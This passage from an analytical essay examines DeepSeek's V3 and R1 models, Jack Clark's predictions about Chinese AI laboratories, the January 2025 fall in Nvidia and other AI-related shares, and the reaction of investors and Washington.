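The 8-bit arithmetic needed similar care. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept too few digits when adding long series of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. Its engineers moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trial runs on models like V2, prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. All this supports Clark's description in May of a team that understood its infrastructure.

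Clark had also predicted that Chinese companies would respond to the export controls by building efficient systems and openly sharing the details. DeepSeek did both within four months. The deadline for his stronger prediction, that they would regularly beat Western laboratories, was around September 2026. V3 is only one case, and in it the two sides were roughly even. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the parameter counts, token counts and chip hours needed to repeat this calculation for their best models, so nobody outside the companies can show that he was right.

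### Was compute the only thing missing?

Clark's boldest claim in 2024 was that compute was the only challenge left for Chinese laboratories. Liang had long said something similar about his own company. In 2023, before DeepSeek had released any models, he told an interviewer that High-Flyer always aimed "to deploy as much computational power as possible". According to ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, he has repeatedly described DeepSeek as short of compute.

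DeepSeek's results fit the claim in part. Chinese researchers could hardly have matched o1 so soon if they had lacked talent or basic ideas. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek prefers to hire people born around 1998 with no more than five years' experience, so it did not depend on veterans of American laboratories. It also seems to keep its staff, since only about five of the well over 100 people named on the R1 paper are marked as having left.

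Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also considers compute important. It notes that several laboratories followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But it doubts that learning from others' discoveries can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. On that view, a laboratory with few chips can match a published advance but still struggle to lead.

It is harder to say how much compute DeepSeek lacked. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said it had 50,000 H100s. Stratechery suspects he was repeating Dylan Patel's estimate, which also covered H800s. If the estimate is right, V3's training used only about 4% of DeepSeek's chips. China as a whole also had spare capacity. ChinaTalk describes reports of idle computing centres from early 2024 onwards, and in September Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United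 States. A laboratory that needs thousands of good chips in one place can be short of them while others sit idle elsewhere, so the compute problem was one of organisation as well as supply.

Data was a second possible weakness. V3 answered 24.9% of SimpleQA's factual questions in English, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and R1 was still far behind o1. On a similar test in Chinese, V3 beat GPT-4o by 64.8% to 59.3%. The mix of text in V3's training data is a more likely reason for this difference between the languages than a general shortage of compute. Liang had attributed half of China's disadvantage to less efficient use of data.

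The most serious objection is that DeepSeek may have depended on American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek states that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include OpenAI's output in the final phase of that training. It concedes that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek copied Claude through fraudulent accounts came in 2026, so it is weak evidence of what Clark could have known in December 2024. But if such copying made a large difference, Chinese laboratories lacked more than chips, because they also needed someone else to build the strongest models first.

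The claim also suited Anthropic, because if China lacked only chips, restricting its access to them was the best way to preserve the American lead. Liang's agreement with Clark is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liang had his own reason to blame the chip ban.

DeepSeek has since stayed close to the leaders. Willison (2026) summed up its newest main model, DeepSeek-V4, as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price", which would also have been a reasonable description of V3. V4's place just behind the frontier doesn't show whether DeepSeek lacks only compute or is good at following other laboratories' discoveries, because either kind of company might well remain in that position for two years.

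## Why did DeepSeek-R1 still surprise markets and governments?

Very little of what frightened investors on 27 January 2025 was new. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier, and R1 had been available for a week. But in the few days before the market fell, people who don't read technical papers learned the news through a free app, just after American companies had announced enormous spending on data centres. Washington's surprise is harder to explain, because officials already knew about the gap in the export controls that had let DeepSeek buy its H800s.

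### The fall in technology shares

Nvidia's shares fell just under 17% that Monday, to $118.42. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters report from that day by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, put the loss in market value at $593 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, and more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%, and an index of chip makers fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025), chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI together lost more than $1 trillion.

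Investors sold only some AI-related assets. The table combines figures from Reuters and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank.

| Company | Business | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Equipment for data centres | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
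| Oracle | Software and data centres | −13.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Search, cloud and AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud | +0.2% |
| Meta (Facebook) | Social networks and AI models | +1.9% |

The heaviest losses fell on companies that sell computing power, or the electricity and equipment it needs. Amazon and Meta, which buy a lot of computing power, ended the day slightly up. This fits the economist Brian Jacobsen's comment to Reuters that DeepSeek could mean less demand for chips, power and large data centres. If investors had mainly feared better Chinese models, they should have sold Meta, whose LLaMA models competed directly with DeepSeek's.

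A small doubt about future demand was enough to cause a fall this large, because Nvidia traded at 56 times its yearly earnings. In the simplest textbook model, a share is worth next year's earnings divided by the gap between the return investors require and the permanent earnings growth they expect. A multiple of 56 implies a gap of about 1.8 percentage points. If investors lower their growth forecast by just under 0.4 of a point, the share price falls 17%. The model is too crude to value a company growing as fast as Nvidia, but it shows how sensitive the price was.

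Nvidia's share price recovered in about three weeks. On 18 February it traded above $143, slightly more than before the fall (The Japan Times, 2025). Its first record close after the fall was $154.31, on 25 June (Leswing, *Nvidia shares hit record*). In February, Nolan (2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said investors had got DeepSeek wrong. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but later sales support him, since Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later (Taboga).

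### Why the reaction came late

American markets were closed on the Monday R1 came out, then traded for four days before the weekend. DeepSeek released its consumer app on 15 January, according to Liu (2025) in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin. On Sunday 26 January it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to Zhao (2025) in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*. Of the possible triggers, the app fits the timing best. Its rank was new and easily understood evidence that Americans would use a Chinese chatbot.

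The interest spread well beyond specialists. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, followed posts in 17 communities on the social network, from AI researchers to marine biologists. R1's launch produced a higher peak than any other AI event they tracked up to August 2026, including the release of GPT-5, and many groups reacted at nearly the same time. Mentions of DeepSeek then fell to a low level and never had a comparable rise again.

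But the app's popularity can't explain why chip makers' shares fell furthest, since a popular chatbot needs more chips. V3's training cost of $5.576 million seemed to give investors a reason to expect lower demand, although it covered only the official training run. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) blamed the frenzy on DeepSeek's prices and on this figure, which headlines had rounded to $6 million. They put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Carew and colleagues correctly gave the $6 million figure as V3's, but they dated V3's launch to 10 January, fifteen days late. Few people outside the field had been following DeepSeek in December, when V3 came out.

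American spending plans made the figure more alarming. On Wednesday 22 January, AI shares rallied on President Trump's announcement of Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. At Christmas, investors had had no such number to compare with V3's cost. A group of Chinese investors and researchers met privately that Sunday to discuss DeepSeek. According to notes that ChinaTalk translated, people were already questioning the $500 billion, and Nvidia had fallen on Friday. On Monday, shares in two of Stargate's backers, Oracle and the Japanese group SoftBank, fell 13.8% and 8.3%.

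There is less evidence that R1's visible reasoning mattered. Taboga calls it unusual for the time, but DeepSeek's November preview had also shown its reasoning, and investors did not panic then. R1's writing, including its poems, moved the Chinese users ChinaTalk describes. Visible reasoning may have made the app more popular, but popularity alone does not explain why investors sold Nvidia shares.

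Poor timing also delayed the news. Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, told ChinaTalk that V3 had appeared the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, and that it took a week to grasp what R1 meant. He joked that DeepSeek should fire its publicist. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing in the same newsletter, thought DeepSeek had deliberately chosen the inauguration date to shake American confidence. They compared it to Huawei's launch of a new phone while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. Neither side had direct evidence of DeepSeek's intentions, but Xu's view fits the Christmas release much better.

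A month before R1, Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, that was cheaper to use and beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Patel and colleagues suggest that Google marketed it badly and that R1 was "a Chinese surprise". Google also published no training cost that might have made investors doubt the demand for chips.

### What studies of the share fall found

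Zhao tried to separate DeepSeek's effect from everything else that moved shares from 21 to 28 January. The method predicts each American company's return from the movements of the whole market, of small companies relative to large ones, and of companies that are cheap relative to their assets. It treats the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the effect of the release.

Companies that sell generative AI or its hardware did 4.6% worse than predicted. Among all other companies, the 733 that had discussed generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls did about 1.2% better than those that hadn't, a difference worth roughly $200 billion in total. So investors seem to have expected cheaper AI to help the companies that use it. Trump's first week in office fell in the same period, but when Zhao sorted companies by how often they had mentioned tariffs or the election, the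 difference disappeared. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its estimate covers the whole week, so it doesn't show whether investors were reacting to the app, the cost figure or something else.

Taboga makes no such adjustments and does not claim to have measured a causal effect. The paper is useful mainly because it compares the reaction to R1 with that of July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, another model close to the frontier. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 for K3's, about half the price of OpenAI's best model at the time. The S&P 500 index fell 1.5% on both occasions, but in 2026 Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while the rival Chinese developer Zhipu lost 35.1%. The contrast supports the view that R1 hurt chip makers because it looked cheap, not just because it was good and Chinese.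 But it is far from proof, because a war involving Iran and a wider fall in chip shares also affected stock prices in July 2026.

### Who else had noticed

Anyone who followed AI closely could have known about DeepSeek in 2024. Patel and Nishball (2024) named it alongside Meta, Google and Anthropic in the subtitle of *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, published on 7 May, six days before Clark's item on V2. The *Financial Times*, which investors read, published a profile on 9 June headlined "The Chinese quant fund-turned-AI pioneer" (cited in *High Flyer* on Kris Yotam's wiki).

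By the end of the year, ChinaTalk had translated Liang Wenfeng's July interview and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". ArnoldIT, an American technology blog, passed this on to its readers on 31 December in *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024). Xu wrote about V3 in his newsletter just after New Year. Patel and colleagues later complained that SemiAnalysis had been praising DeepSeek for months while the American public "has not cared".

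Clark's own remarks had reached DeepSeek's founder. Yu Lili, who interviewed Liang in July 2024 for a brand of the Chinese business site 36Kr, cited them as a sign of the company's reputation in Silicon Valley. The interview's introduction quotes Clark on the talent of DeepSeek's staff and the future of Chinese models. In May he had written that Chinese-made models would be "a thing", but ChinaTalk's translation of Yu's Chinese has the stronger phrase "a force to be reckoned with". Yu also asked Liang about the "inscrutable wizards" Clark had imagined. "There are no wizards," Liang answered. He said that most of the team were recent graduates and doctoral students, and that nobody who worked on V2 had come back to China from abroad.

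Clark relied on the same interview in December, when he argued that DeepSeek lacked only chips. His remarks had reached China's technology press within two months, but were still circulating among people who already cared about language models.

Even in China that group may have been small. ChinaTalk wrote on 28 January 2025 that before December 2024 DeepSeek "was rarely mentioned in China's AI community". It gave no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the price war that DeepSeek had started with V2 in May 2024. DeepSeek had cut the cost of running a model to 1 yuan per million tokens, by Yu's estimate about one-seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance priced its own flagship model to match, and other large companies followed, so they must have been paying attention. People nicknamed DeepSeek the "Pinduoduo of AI", after a discount shopping company. Perhaps Chinese researchers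 knew it as a cheap supplier but did not yet think of it as a leading laboratory.

### Knowing about DeepSeek and misjudging it

The price war is also a reason to doubt that ignorance fully explains the surprise. In May 2024, as in January 2025, a Chinese company had used better engineering to offer a good model very cheaply. Investors who noticed evidently did not think this threatened Nvidia, whose shares rose 171% in 2024.

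In January many drew the opposite conclusion, that efficient models would need fewer chips. But Heim and Huang point out that while better methods let a small laboratory reach a given level of ability with less computing power, they also let a company with far more chips build a stronger model than before. On the day of the fall, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. He had reason to hope this would happen with chips, because Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres, but Patel and colleagues saw early signs of it that week in the rising price of renting Nvidia's chips. They also noted that a month earlier investors had the reverse worry, that AI progress was running out.

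Some professionals were confused about basic facts. Daniel Morgan, a manager at a trust company that owned almost a million Nvidia shares, told Reuters that the fall was an overreaction. He was probably right, but his reason was that DeepSeek's model ran on phones and personal computers rather than in data centres. The full R1 was far too large for those devices, although people could run small models derived from it at home. Experts also disagreed about how many H800s DeepSeek had. Participants in the Chinese meeting thought it might have 3,000, while Patel and colleagues believed it had about 10,000.

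Understanding R1 well did not help much in predicting the reaction. Six days before the fall, Ben Thompson of Stratechery had written about the model, its low cost and what it meant for the chip ban. On 27 January he admitted that he had "totally failed to anticipate" how it would change the wider debate about the United States and China. He now thought the biggest shock was that China had caught up at all, because so many people had assumed it was bad at software.

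### Washington

The day before the fall, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957. On the day of the fall, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wakeup call" and added that it could be a positive development. House committees later took evidence from specialists, including Clark.

The Sputnik comparison captures how people reacted better than it describes what happened. DeepSeek had announced R1's abilities two months in advance, and it gave away the finished model, which Andreessen himself called "a profound gift to the world". Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, a column for the *Observer*, argued that the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek.

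Officials had prepared for much of what alarmed the politicians. According to CSIS, they had known about the H800 problem for two years when R1 appeared. Serious controls began only when they banned the chip, little more than a year before R1. Heim and Huang thought it was too early to call the controls a failure, because Chinese companies were still using data centres they had built before the ban. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. A week before R1, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a much broader set of chip rules. The framework left one gap, because Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20, which is poor for training models but good for running them.

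That record shows that officials took Chinese AI seriously, but not that they were watching DeepSeek in particular. The administration that wrote the rules left office the day R1 came out.

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson describes a precedent from September 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Specialists had known for a year that SMIC could make such chips, but Thompson recalls that Washington was "totally blindsided". He thinks its alarm led to the tighter export controls of October 2023.
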